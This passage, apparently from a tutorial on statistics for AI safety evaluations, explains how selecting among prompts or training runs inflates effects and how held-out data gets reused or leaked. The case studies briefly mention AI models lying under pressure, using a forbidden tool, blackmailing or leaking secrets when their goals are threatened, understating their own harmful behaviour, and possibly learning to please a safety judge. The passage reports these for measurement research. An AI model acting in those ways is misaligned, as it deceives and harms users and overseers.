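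When the arms are training methods, the cluster can be a whole training run. One experiment in Zhang's study compared seven such arms in the household-task simulation. One arm rewarded the agent only for completing the task. Others also credited individual steps according to different scores, and some used shuffled or inverted scores as controls. Zhang trained each arm three times and tested every trained agent on the same 128 held-out tasks. Average success rates ranged from 29.7% to 44.5%, and the model scored 42.2% without this training.

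Zhang preregistered six comparisons, and all six were inconclusive. The smallest effects they could reliably detect ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points, or from 19.3 to 89.7 points at the strictest threshold in Holm's correction. An effect of 89.7 points was impossible because the starting success rates were far from both 0% and 100%.

Four of the six were equivalence tests with a margin of 3 points. In one of them, crediting steps with scores from a judge model raised the success rate by 0.5 points over rewarding task completion alone, but the interval ran from −19.9 to +20.9, which is too wide to show equivalence. The three pairs of training runs differed by −7.8, +8.6 and +0.8 points. With only three differences, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. Adding held-out tasks would have done little to narrow it. If the spread between these runs is typical, showing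 equivalence within 3 points would take more than 60 training runs of each arm.

With so few runs, one run can change the direction of a result. One agent trained on inverted scores succeeded on only 9.4% of tasks because it wrote most of its actions in a format that the simulation rejected. Agents trained on inverted scores did 7.3 points worse than those trained on the original scores when that run was included, but 1.6 points better when it was excluded. Zhang's plan had no rule for excluding runs, so Zhang kept the run in the main analysis and reported the result without it separately.

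### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with 400 items has to split them between a development set, used to choose a prompt, and a held-out set. A larger development set makes them more likely to choose a good prompt, but it leaves fewer held-out items and so widens the interval. The table uses the earlier case of eight prompts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The third column shows how much safer the chosen prompt truly is, on average, than the average prompt.

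| Development items | Held-out items | True advantage of the chosen prompt | Held-out 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 1.3 points | ±3.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.6 points | ±4.4 |
| 300 | 100 | 1.7 points | ±6.2 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.8 points | None |

Increasing the development set from 200 items to 300 improves the choice by only about 0.15 points but widens the interval by almost 2 points. In this case, a developer who needs the estimate should therefore hold out at least half the items.

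The argument for a large held-out split is stronger if responses are limited and new items are easy to obtain. A development item needs nine responses, one for each arm, while a held-out item needs two. The original plan of 200 items in each split takes 2,200 responses. With 100 development items, the same number of responses would cover 650 held-out items and give an interval of about ±2.4 points.

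A development split can also be too small. Hu and Tang tested this with MIPROv2, a program that searches a set of candidate instructions for the best one. The task, TREC, was to sort questions into 50 types. They measured accuracy, so a positive gain here is an improvement. They ran the program five times with 16 selection items and five times with 256, using nearly the same candidate instructions in both cases.

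| Selection items | Gain on the selection items | Gain on 600 held-out items | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |

(Gains are in percentage points, and the overstatement comes from unrounded figures.)

The larger selection set nearly doubled the real gain and did better in all five pairs of runs. The program's own scores differed by less than a point, so they would hardly have shown this. On the bank messages, where the candidates differed little, the program reported a gain of 2.5 points with 256 items, but the real gain was only 0.1. With 16 items, it reported a gain of 5.0 points but chose instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the one it started with.

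A larger selection set also leaves less of the budget for trying candidates. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that writes new instructions after examining its errors. With a budget of 2,250 scored responses on TREC, GEPA built up 91 candidates with 16 selection items and only 9 with 256. The real gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but the small set's estimate was 26.5 points too high, while the large set's was 1.9 points too low. Searching widely with few selection items can therefore be reasonable as long as someone measures the result on other items.

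Dividing an already small set may leave too few items for either choosing a rewrite or checking it. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a rewrite on 8 of the 16 selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other 8. Over all settings, final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than when the loop accepted any apparent improvement, with a standard error of 1.2, so it is unclear whether the rule reduced accuracy overall. For the larger of two models on TREC, accuracy was 6.4 points lower with the rule. The loops accepted 10 rewrites instead of 19, and probably rejected some real improvements.

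Hu and Tang also tested a single check at the end, scoring only the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds. The items in this check had never influenced the selection. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of the reported gain, in points.

| Source of the reported gain | Loops with 16 selection items | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection items themselves | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
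| 16 held-out items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 held-out items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 held-out items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For the loops with 16 selection items, a check on 64 held-out items took 128 scored responses, a tenth of the number the loop had used to compare candidates. The check removed an average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error by almost two-thirds. The remaining error of 5.7 points was still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2, and Hu and Tang estimate that distinguishing gains of a few points from noise would take a few hundred items.

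For the loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own figure was 1.8 points too high on average. Checking on 64 held-out items removed that bias but added enough random error to make the typical error larger. A held-out split of that size can still catch a large overstatement, but it is too small to show whether a gain of 2 or 3 points is real.

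## What have published studies found on their held-out data?

A difference that is large relative to its noise will nearly always appear again in a second measurement. Differences between arms in safety studies are often much smaller relative to their noise, and published checks on them have had mixed results.

### An early check with large differences

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tested whether GPT-4 could replace the people who judge whether a document is relevant to a web search. They wrote 32 prompts by switching five features on and off. One feature, for example, was an instruction to rate a document's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score. They ran every prompt on 3,000 query-document pairs and compared GPT-4's labels with those of trained assessors. They used Cohen's kappa, which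 is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The plainest prompt scored 0.38 and the best scored 0.64.

Thomas and colleagues had chosen the best prompt using the same documents they scored it on, so they checked the choice with 1,000 random splits. In each split, they picked the prompt with the highest kappa on 1,500 documents and compared it with the plainest prompt on the other 1,500. The chosen prompt had the higher kappa in all 1,000 splits. They also reworded the best prompt in 42 ways, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. In 989 splits, the version with the highest kappa on one half also had a higher kappa than the original wording on the other half. They concluded that switching to the best variant is safe.

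That conclusion is sound for their prompts, but the test was easy to pass because the best prompt led the plainest by 0.26 and both 95% intervals extended only about 0.02 either side. In the example with eight safety prompts, by contrast, the gaps between arms are about as large as the noise.

The 1,000 splits also all divide the same 3,000 documents, so they aren't independent confirmations. A prompt that happened to suit those documents would do well on both halves of most splits. The documents belong to 250 search topics, with about twelve per topic on average, so a random split usually puts documents from the same topic in both halves. The check therefore covers new documents but not new topics, although Thomas and colleagues had named both as risks. They counted how often the chosen prompt won but didn't report how much of its lead it lost on the second half.

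### Thirteen claims and one test run

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examines whether language models can predict their own behaviour, and reports figures for both development and test data for many of its findings. It uses nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Each test has several conditions. In the test where the user objects, each condition is an academic subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject.

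The arms in this study are methods of predicting those rates. One method describes the situation and asks the model how often it would misbehave. Another also shows it the exact test questions. A third averages the rates measured on other models, without asking the model itself. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across a test's conditions, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship. An effect is the difference between two correlations, so the figures below aren't percentage points.

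Blandfort and Pawar split each test by whole units, such as subjects or types of decision. They chose each method's wording and settings on the development split, using results from six small and medium-sized models. They applied the same settings to three larger models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ninth test had no development split, so they ran it with settings chosen on the other eight. They wrote down thirteen claims before scoring any predictions on the test split, then evaluated that split once.

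They set most of the bounds with simple rules:

- If the claim was that a method is weak, its test score had to stay below its development score plus 0.10. Asking a model to compare two situations, for example, scored +0.16 in development, which set the bound at +0.26. The test score was +0.22, so the claim held.
- For two claims that one group of predictions has no advantage over another, the top of the 95% interval had to stay below 0.05. This margin is a fifth of the +0.25 that the strongest way of asking a model had scored in development.
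- If the claim was that one method beats another, the interval for the difference had to exclude zero.

They also wrote the text they would publish if a claim failed, which made it harder to soften a failure afterwards. Nine claims held, one held partly and three failed. The outcomes differed by type of claim.

| What was claimed | Claims | Held | Held partly | Did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
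| An effect exists | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A method is weak, or has no advantage | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| An effect is largest on particular tests | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the claims predicted a weak result or no advantage. Selection tends to exaggerate effects, so it is less likely to produce a false claim that an effect is small than a false claim that one is large. It is more likely to distort claims about which tests show an effect most strongly, because each test supplies only part of the data. Neither of the two claims of this kind held completely.

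The next table gives some figures from both splits. "Self-advantage" is how much better a model's predictions fit its own behaviour than other models' behaviour.

| Quantity | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation when the model sees the exact questions | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Correlation when using the average of other models' behaviour | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Correlation when the model compares two situations | +0.16 | +0.22 |
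| Gain from showing real questions to the scenario writer | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| Self-advantage on the forbidden-tool test | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Self-advantage on the knowledge test | +0.17 | +0.03 |

The first three rows are averages over eight tests. They changed little, even though Blandfort and Pawar had tuned the methods on the development split. The claims that fared worst are in the last three rows.

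### How three of the claims failed

The clearest failure concerned a method that predicts a model's behaviour by observing it rather than questioning it. A second model writes new scenarios, and the researchers count how often the tested model misbehaves in them. In development, the predictions were much better when the scenario writer had seen the real test questions, with a gain of +0.22. On the test split, the difference was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.09. This is consistent with a small gain, but not with one near +0.22.

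In development, the correlation averaged 0.00 over seven of the tests when the writer hadn't seen the questions and +0.26 when it had. On the test split, both versions averaged about +0.10 over eight tests, so the weaker method's score rose and the stronger one's fell. The researchers had written the claim after seeing the gap between the two methods, and a low score by chance for the weaker method could have widened that gap as much as a high score by chance for the stronger one.

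Blandfort and Pawar note that the quantities based on the fewest conditions changed the most between the development and test splits. The test split had only seven conditions for the test with a simulated airline agent and ten for the forbidden-tool test. On the airline test, the correlation for the version with real questions went from +0.34 in development to −0.14 on the test split. If the predicted and measured rates are unrelated, a correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.41 over seven conditions and about 0.33 over ten. Averaging over several models reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, because the models face the same conditions.

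Blandfort and Pawar predicted that models would have at most a small advantage in predicting themselves, and that it would come mainly from the forbidden-tool and knowledge tests. The overall advantage was small, at +0.02, but it was negative on the forbidden-tool test and close to zero on the knowledge test. Chance in development may not be the only reason, because all of the forbidden-tool scenarios about cyber-security were in the test split and none were in development. That change and the selection effect would both lower the forbidden-tool figure, and the published results don't separate them.

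The third claim was that larger models are no better than smaller ones at describing their own behaviour. The measured advantage was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The top of the interval is far above the allowed 0.05, so the claim didn't hold, but this doesn't show that larger models are better. The claim is therefore unresolved under the four verdicts described earlier. The study's central claim was that a model predicts its own behaviour no better when the question is about itself than when it is about AI agents in general. The estimate was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.04, so that claim held, though only by 0.01.

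The claim that held only partly was a ranking of the tests by how much of the behaviour is specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted which two tests would rank highest and which two lowest. They were right about the lowest two, but the forbidden-tool test, which they had expected in the top two, came fourth.

### How much the frozen claims establish

Blandfort and Pawar froze their claims, so they could not change them to fit the test results, but the count of nine still depends on the rules they chose. Without the allowance of 0.10, at least two of the nine would have failed. The score for comparing two situations rose from +0.16 to +0.22. The score for observing the model in new scenarios, without real questions, rose to +0.105 from about +0.02, the development score implied by its bound of +0.12.

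That second claim also depended on which tests counted. The rules applied only to the eight tests with a development split. On the ninth, which measures whether an agent will resort to blackmail or leak secrets when its goals are threatened, the same method scored +0.56, the best of any method. Including that test raises the method's average to +0.14, above the bound. Blandfort and Pawar report this, and they followed their rule as written. But the result matters to anyone planning to use the method on a new kind of test, because the ninth test is the only one for which Blandfort and Pawar had tuned nothing.

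In their abstract, Blandfort and Pawar describe as robust a finding that was not among the thirteen claims. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour are 0.15 lower when the question is about the model itself than when it is about AI agents in general, with an interval from −0.19 to −0.11. They made this comparison after seeing the test results, and they label it descriptive in the main text. The finding is probably real, because the effect is large compared with its interval and a related claim they had fixed in advance held, with models understating their rates on all eight tests. The size of the effect still needs a second measurement.

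The intervals may also be too narrow, because Blandfort and Pawar treated each combination of a model and a test as a separate observation. All the models share the same nine tests, and six of the twelve entries are three models entered twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. For a claim about new tests, the number of independent observations is closer to nine than to the roughly 90 combinations they scored.

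### Three ways of retraining a reasoning model

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared actual unsafe rates. They started with VibeThinker-3B, a small open model trained to reason through problems, and tried to make it refuse more harmful requests. Their arms were three training methods:

- *Evolution strategies* (ES) makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes, scores their responses, and moves the model toward the changes that scored well.
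- *ESPG*, the method they propose, does the same but also pulls the model back toward its original weights at each step.
- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) generates eight responses to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

Latif and colleagues trained all three arms with a guardrail, a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests. Every 50 steps, they scored the model on 40 validation prompts. They kept each arm's version from step 150, where the validation score peaked. They then removed the guardrail and tested each arm on 200 other harmful prompts, with eight responses per prompt. A language model labelled each complete response, including the visible reasoning, as safe or unsafe.

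| Arm | Training prompts | Unsafe rate | Effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B (baseline) | – | 15.4% | – | – |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | −5.5 | −7.6 to −3.5 |
| ES | 30 | 13.8% | −1.7 | −3.9 to +0.4 |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.6 |

(The effects come from unrounded rates.)

ESPG's reduction is clear and appeared on both benchmarks that supplied the prompts (−3.6 points on one and −7.4 on the other). The result for ES is unresolved. GRPO's interval is consistent with only a small change in either direction. Latif and colleagues also compared ESPG directly with ES and found ESPG 3.8 points safer, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.1. The comparison between ESPG and GRPO is less informative about the training methods, because GRPO was trained on different prompts and generated far fewer responses during training.

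Latif and colleagues averaged eight responses per prompt because simpler tests had given inconsistent results. They had evaluated the same trained models twice with *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks its most likely next word. The recorded settings matched, so the results should have been nearly identical. But GRPO looked 3.0 points less safe than the baseline in the first evaluation and 5.5 points safer in the second. With only the second evaluation, a researcher would have reported the same effect for GRPO as the table shows for ESPG. ESPG beat ES both times, by 7.0 and 2.5 points.

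GRPO's swing of 8.5 points is surprisingly large. Judging from the interval in the table, effects from two runs with one randomly sampled response per prompt would typically differ by about 3.6 points or less. Some unrecorded difference between the greedy evaluations may therefore have contributed. Either way, a held-out split couldn't have prevented the swing, because both evaluations used the same prompts and trained models.

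### Earlier runs on the same test prompts

Latif and colleagues did not use the 200 test prompts for training or for choosing the step, but they disclose that they had evaluated earlier runs on them. Those runs included a pair trained for about 100 steps, which showed no effect on the test prompts in either arm. The researchers then increased the training length to 300 steps. Because this change followed a test result, the test prompts were to that extent part of the development process.

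The earlier runs probably didn't create the effect. ESPG's measured reduction is 5.5 points with a standard error of about 1.05, so it is more than five standard errors from zero. Suppose, as a pessimistic case, that Latif and colleagues had trained eight equally ineffective versions and reported the one that looked safest on the test prompts. By the earlier formula, that version would on average look about 1 point safer than it really was (1.42 × 1.05 / √2). The earlier runs may still have made the reported reduction somewhat too large, and Latif and colleagues say that confirming the result will take new test prompts.

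Each arm was trained only once, so the table's intervals leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the variation between training seeds. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, the interval for ESPG as a method becomes roughly −9.9 to −1.1. The comparison with ES involves two training runs, so its interval widens more, and ESPG could be anywhere from about 9.8 points safer than ES to 2.2 points less safe. So the evidence that ESPG made this particular model safer is stronger than the evidence that the pull toward the original weights generally helps.

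Claude Opus 4.8 scored responses during training and also labelled those in the final test, using similar criteria. A trained model may therefore have learned to produce responses that this judge rates as safer but another judge or a person wouldn't. ES improved much less than ESPG with about as much feedback from the judge, so exposure to the judge can't fully explain ESPG's improvement.

### Why the validation and test figures can't be compared

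Comparing a development effect with a held-out effect helps only if the researcher measured both the same way. In the ESPG study, almost everything changed between validation and test.

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 200 others |
| Guardrail | Present | Removed |
| What the judge gave | A graded reward between 0 and 1 | A label of safe or unsafe |
| Purpose | Choosing the training step | Estimating the effect |

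The settings for generating responses also differed. If an arm did well on validation and badly on the test, the cause could be selection, the missing guardrail, the new prompts or any of the other changes. A fall in average reward also can't be converted into percentage points.

Training rewards predicted the test results poorly. GRPO had the highest average training reward, 0.855, but improved least on the test. It was trained on different prompts, which may explain some of this. ES and ESPG used the same 30 prompts and had almost identical training rewards, 0.793 and 0.784, yet they differed by 3.8 points on the test. A developer choosing an arm by training reward would have had little reason to pick ESPG.

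Latif and colleagues could have measured the selection effect by running the baseline and all three arms on the validation prompts without the guardrail, using the same response settings and labels as in the test. This would have needed no further training. With only 40 prompts, the comparison would have been noisy, but both figures would have measured the same thing.

### Searching for a better judge of clinical notes

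*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests whether a language model judge can tell when an automatically written medical note leaves out something said in the consultation. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete and accurate note and one copy containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

A judge scoring at random would give the flawed note in a pair the lower score half the time. Across eight designs, judges gave the lower score to notes with added or altered content in 79% to 94% of pairs, but to notes with missing facts in only 50% to 63%. The researchers then tried to improve the judges, partly by using GEPA to search for better instructions.

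The researchers used a grouped split for this search, so all pairs from one consultation stayed on the same side. The main evaluation set had 495 pairs from 112 consultations. Before the search began, they reserved 47 of these consultations, with 151 pairs, for the final check. They used the other 65 to write instructions and decide which to accept. An earlier exploratory search had used 22 different consultations, which they removed from the evaluation of every judge.

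According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, changing the wording, voting among several judgements and this kind of automated search made judges flag notes more or less often, but didn't make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. A held-out split can reveal this problem only if the measure accounts for false alarms. Suppose new instructions make a judge flag 30% of all notes instead of 20%, whether or not anything is missing. The judge will catch 50% more omissions on both the development and held-out splits, but this gain is worthless because false alarms will also rise by 50%. The study avoided this problem by also measuring how often judges flagged complete notes.

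Automated search with GEPA did produce one useful set of instructions, under which the judge listed the facts in the consultation and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This judge detected 36.9% of the notes with missing facts and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. A separate program that the researchers designed around the same idea detected 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. These figures come from the whole evaluation set, whereas the study's held-out claims are based on the 47 reserved consultations.

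The researchers also tested the judges on notes from three commercial products. A hospital would need a threshold for raising an alarm in order to use a judge, but none of the thresholds they had set on their own benchmark carried over to these notes. After they recalibrated the judge that used GEPA's instructions, it again detected more omissions than the best of the eight original designs, with half as many false alarms.

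### Is there a general survival rate?

Nine of the thirteen claims (69%) survived a held-out check, but these cases don't support a general survival rate for chosen effects. A claim in *Strangers to Themselves* could hold because a method stayed weak, whereas ESPG had to reduce unsafe responses. The 1,000 splits of the relevance labels all tested essentially one choice. The standard for passing also varied, from an interval that excludes zero to only beating the baseline.

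Even for one kind of claim and one pass mark, the share of claims that survive depends on the number of held-out items. Suppose developers test many safety prompts on held-out data, and half of the prompts lower the unsafe rate by 4 percentage points while the other half have no effect. Each prompt's labels differ from the baseline's on one item in ten, and a prompt survives if the 95% interval for its change in the unsafe rate is entirely below zero.

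| Held-out items | Working prompts that survive | Useless prompts that survive | All prompts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44% | 2.5% | 23% |
| 480 | 80% | 2.5% | 41% |
| 2,000 | Nearly all | 2.5% | 51% |

The prompts are the same in every row, but the survival rate more than doubles. The rate would also change if the developers tried more prompts before choosing, or if fewer of them worked. Researchers may also be less inclined to publish a method after it fails its check, which would bias a rate taken from published studies.

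A survival rate would also leave out good candidates that never reached the held-out check. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) report that a version they had rejected on development data did not look worse on 290 fresh items, but they caution that a single run can't justify adopting it.

The amount of shrinkage varies just as widely. The apparent losses in SkillsBench shrank by more than four-fifths on held-out runs, while the correlation for models shown the exact questions in *Strangers to Themselves* stayed at +0.25. Each of those losses came from only a few runs, whereas the correlation is an average over many models and tests. When a study has no held-out check, readers can judge the likely shrinkage better from the number of candidates, the noise in each estimate and the spread of the true effects than from the shrinkage in another study.

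## How does a held-out split stop being held out?

A developer can spoil a held-out split without reading any of its items. Suppose the chosen safety prompt shows no effect on the 200 held-out items. The developer rewrites it and runs the items again, and after several rewrites one version looks 5 points safer. Each rewrite depended on an earlier held-out result, so the developer was using the held-out split to choose a prompt, and the 5-point figure is biased just as a development figure would be. This is called *adaptive reuse*, and it turns the held-out items into development data.

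### Choices fixed in advance and adaptive choices

If the developer had written all the versions before seeing any held-out result, the damage would be limited and easy to calculate. Let k be the number of versions, n the number of held-out items, and s the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between an arm and the baseline. The largest error among the k measured effects is then roughly

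> k choices fixed in advance: s × √(log k / n)
>
> k adaptive choices, at worst: s × √(k / n)

The first formula contains a logarithm because large errors are rare. The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds t standard errors falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the largest of k errors is typically no more than about √(2 log k) standard errors.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) shows how adaptive choices can do much more harm. In its example, a researcher wants to predict an outcome from d measurements, none of them truly related to it. The researcher first checks each measurement separately and finds a chance correlation with the outcome of about 1/√n, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The researcher then reverses the measurements with negative correlations and adds all d together, so the chance correlations add up to about d/√n. Dividing by √d, to keep the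 sum on the same scale as a single measurement, leaves a correlation of about √(d/n). The researcher has used the results of many checks, each of which found almost nothing, to build a predictor that fits this data but has no real predictive power.

In the example with eight safety prompts, n is 200. Any two arms' labels differ on one item in ten, so s is about 0.32. The figures below are in percentage points and show only orders of magnitude, because the formulas leave out constant factors.

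| Looks at the held-out split | Fixed in advance | Adaptive worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

If the labels differ on only 10% of items, no measured effect can exceed 10 points, so in the worst case 20 adaptive looks could produce any possible result. With 100 versions fixed in advance, the error would still be only about 5 points.

A developer who rewrites one prompt a few times is unlikely to approach the worst case, which requires combining the results of many evaluations on the held-out split. An automatic search that receives exact held-out scores could come closer, because it can try many small changes and keep every one that seems to help.

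### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm that lets a researcher consult a held-out split many times. The algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the held-out data. It answers questions about averages, such as a prompt's unsafe rate, in these steps:

1. The researcher sets a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
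2. For each question, it calculates the answer on both the development and the held-out split.
3. It adds further noise to the threshold and compares the result with the gap between the two answers.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the development answer unchanged, and the budget stays the same.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added, takes one unit from the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
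6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

This example uses a threshold of 4 points and ignores the noise in it. If a prompt's unsafe rate is 9% in development and 10.5% on the held-out items, the developer gets 9%. If the rates are 8% and 14%, the developer gets a value close to 14%, perhaps 13.6%, and uses one unit of budget.

The developer therefore learns from most answers only that the development figure is roughly right, which gives little to exploit. The noise hides the influence of individual held-out items, which prevents the developer from tailoring a prompt to them. This property comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing whether any one person is in the data. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, provided that few of the questions use up budget.

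Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with 10,000 examples in each split. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen at random, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on fresh data. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both splits. The analyst then built a classifier from the 500 kept attributes with the largest correlations in the development split. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the development split and an ordinary held-out split. The two splits agreed because the analyst had used both to choose the attributes, so comparing them would not have revealed the overfitting.

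When the analyst consulted the held-out split only through Thresholdout, the false accuracy disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. These experiments used a 4-point threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

Thresholdout is not usable with a few hundred safety prompts. For ten questions, a budget of one and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about a million held-out items at a tolerance of 10 points and over six million at 4 points. Dwork and colleagues note that they didn't intend the values in the proof for direct use, and 10,000 examples were enough in their experiment.

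Even with more practical settings, 200 items would be too few. If a prompt's true unsafe rate is 15%, the difference between its measured rates on the two splits has a standard deviation of 3.6 points from chance alone. A 4-point threshold would therefore use budget on about a quarter of the questions even if the developer had not selected among prompts. A higher threshold would save budget but miss the errors that matter. The best-looking of eight useless prompts appears 2.25 points safer than it is, and the algorithm would usually return that inflated development figure.

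### Answering only pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok's own proposal, the Generic Holdout, reveals even less. The developer submits a prompt and a test, and learns only whether the prompt passed, not the measured effect, the p-value or the responses. The developer must stop after a small, preset number of passes.

To see why this works, suppose the developer will stop at the first pass. Until then, every answer is "fail". The developer could have written the same series of prompts beforehand by imagining that each one had failed, so the held-out data had no influence on which prompts came next. The looks are adaptive in form but no more harmful than choices fixed in advance. If the developer tests up to t prompts and stops after c passes, and each useless prompt has a probability p of passing, then

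> chance of accepting any useless prompt ≤ t^c × p

The developer can keep this chance below 5% by making each test stricter. The table shows how many held-out items the developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point reduction in the running example.

| Prompts tested, at most | Stop after | p-value needed to pass | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 pass | 0.05 | 480 |
| 20 | 1 pass | 0.0025 | 920 |
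| 100 | 1 pass | 0.0005 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 2 passes | 0.000125 | 1,350 |

Going from 20 prompts to 100 requires only a quarter more items, which is far more practical than Thresholdout. But 200 items would still be too few, because even with 20 prompts the developer could reliably detect only reductions of about 8 points or more.

The two methods also reach their limits for different reasons. Thresholdout uses up some of its budget each time a development result fails to hold up on the held-out split, so a developer with many poor candidates soon exhausts it. The Generic Holdout allows many failures but few successes, which suits a search for one good prompt. Nakkiran and Błasiok don't claim the mathematics is new, since Dwork and colleagues' paper already contains a similar pass-or-fail method that limits failures instead of passes.

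A safety study usually needs the size of the effect as well as a pass-or-fail result. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another held-out set for measuring whatever passes. Someone also has to run the tests without revealing the details. Nakkiran and Błasiok propose that scientific journals could hold the data and return one-word answers. Within a company, a colleague or a locked program could do the same, as long as the developer can't open the transcripts of failed runs.

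### Sixteen candidates and one confirmation set

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how often a program used its held-out data. The program repairs an AI agent that answers questions about long chat histories. A language model looks at the agent's failures on 50 development questions and drafts a change, usually to the agent's instructions. If the change helps on those questions, the program tests it on 100 others, the confirmation set, and keeps it unless accuracy falls. Nakajima ran this process five times, each with a different random split of the same 500-question benchmark.

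| What happened to the candidate changes | Number |
|---|---|
| Drafted | 44 |
| Rejected before running | 1 |
| Rejected on the development questions | 27 |
| Rejected on the confirmation questions | 2 |
| Kept | 14 |

Sixteen candidates reached a confirmation set and fourteen passed. Nakajima argues that the confirmation sets exerted little selection pressure because so few candidates failed. This is partly right, since no candidate failed in three of the five runs, and those runs would have ended with the same changes without a confirmation set. But the rule was very easy to pass. It only required that a change not lower the measured accuracy, and a change with no effect has at least an even chance of meeting that requirement.

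The chained decisions are a bigger concern. The run with the largest gain raised accuracy by 10 points, correcting 11 answers and spoiling 1 (p = 0.006). In that run, the program had kept four changes in a row, using the same 100 questions to decide each time. Each new change built on changes that had already done well on those questions, so the last result did not come from fresh data. Nakajima points out that this can inflate the false positive rate and that the p-value is not corrected for it.

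A method from Dwork and colleagues' paper puts a rough limit on the inflation. Four pass-or-fail answers can form at most 16 patterns. If the program could have received no more than four answers, the chance of a false positive is at most 16 times the stated one, or about 0.10. The true inflation is probably much smaller, but this limit alone can't rule out chance. Nakajima proposes testing the final system on a third set of questions that neither stage has used.

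### Test phrases in an agent's own lexicon

Held-out items can also influence development before anyone has scored them. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) built an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. When a question is ambiguous, the agent should ask what the user means. To recognise such questions, it uses a list of phrases that Lee wrote by hand.

Lee had divided 400 tasks into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing, keeping tasks made from the same template together. While looking into inconsistent labels, Lee found five phrases in the lexicon that appeared in none of the development or validation questions. They matched all 16 ambiguous tasks in the test split and no other test tasks. Lee concluded that the phrases could only have come from the test split.

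Lee removed the phrases before running any model on the test, confirmed that the lexicon gave the same output on every other question, and added an automatic check for phrases that match only test tasks. Lee also predicted in writing that the agent's score would fall. The agent handled 4 of the 16 ambiguous tasks correctly, and 43 of the 80 tasks overall. If the phrases had let it handle all 16, it would have scored 55 out of 80, and its lead over a larger model without these tools would have grown from 24 percentage points to 39.

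Lee still declined to call the test split clean. The phrases showed that the person designing the agent knew something about the test, which could have influenced other decisions, such as which features to build. Removing the five phrases can't undo those decisions. Lee therefore describes the result as a single evaluation on frozen data "with disclosed prior exposure". This seems the right standard, because the phrases were easy to find as text in a file, but a design decision based on the same knowledge would leave no such trace.

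The validation split became less held out in a more ordinary way, through repeated use. Lee evaluated the agent on it six times during development and once more to set a threshold for when the agent should decline to answer or call a larger model. With this threshold, the agent got one more task right on the validation data used to set it, but two fewer on the test data. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Lee had decided in advance to run the test only once, so did not try a better threshold on it.

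### Keeping the best of several random splits

A random split protects against selection only if the developer doesn't choose the split by its results. Suppose a prompt has a measured effect of exactly zero over all 400 items. On a random half, its measured effect will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.58 points. If the developer tries ten random splits and keeps the one with the best held-out result, the prompt will look about 2.4 points safer on average (1.54 standard deviations). The developer could still truthfully describe that split as random.

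On the development half of the chosen split, the prompt would look about 2.4 points less safe, because the effects on the two halves must average zero. A much better effect on the held-out half than on the development half can therefore be a sign of this practice, but it can also arise by chance.

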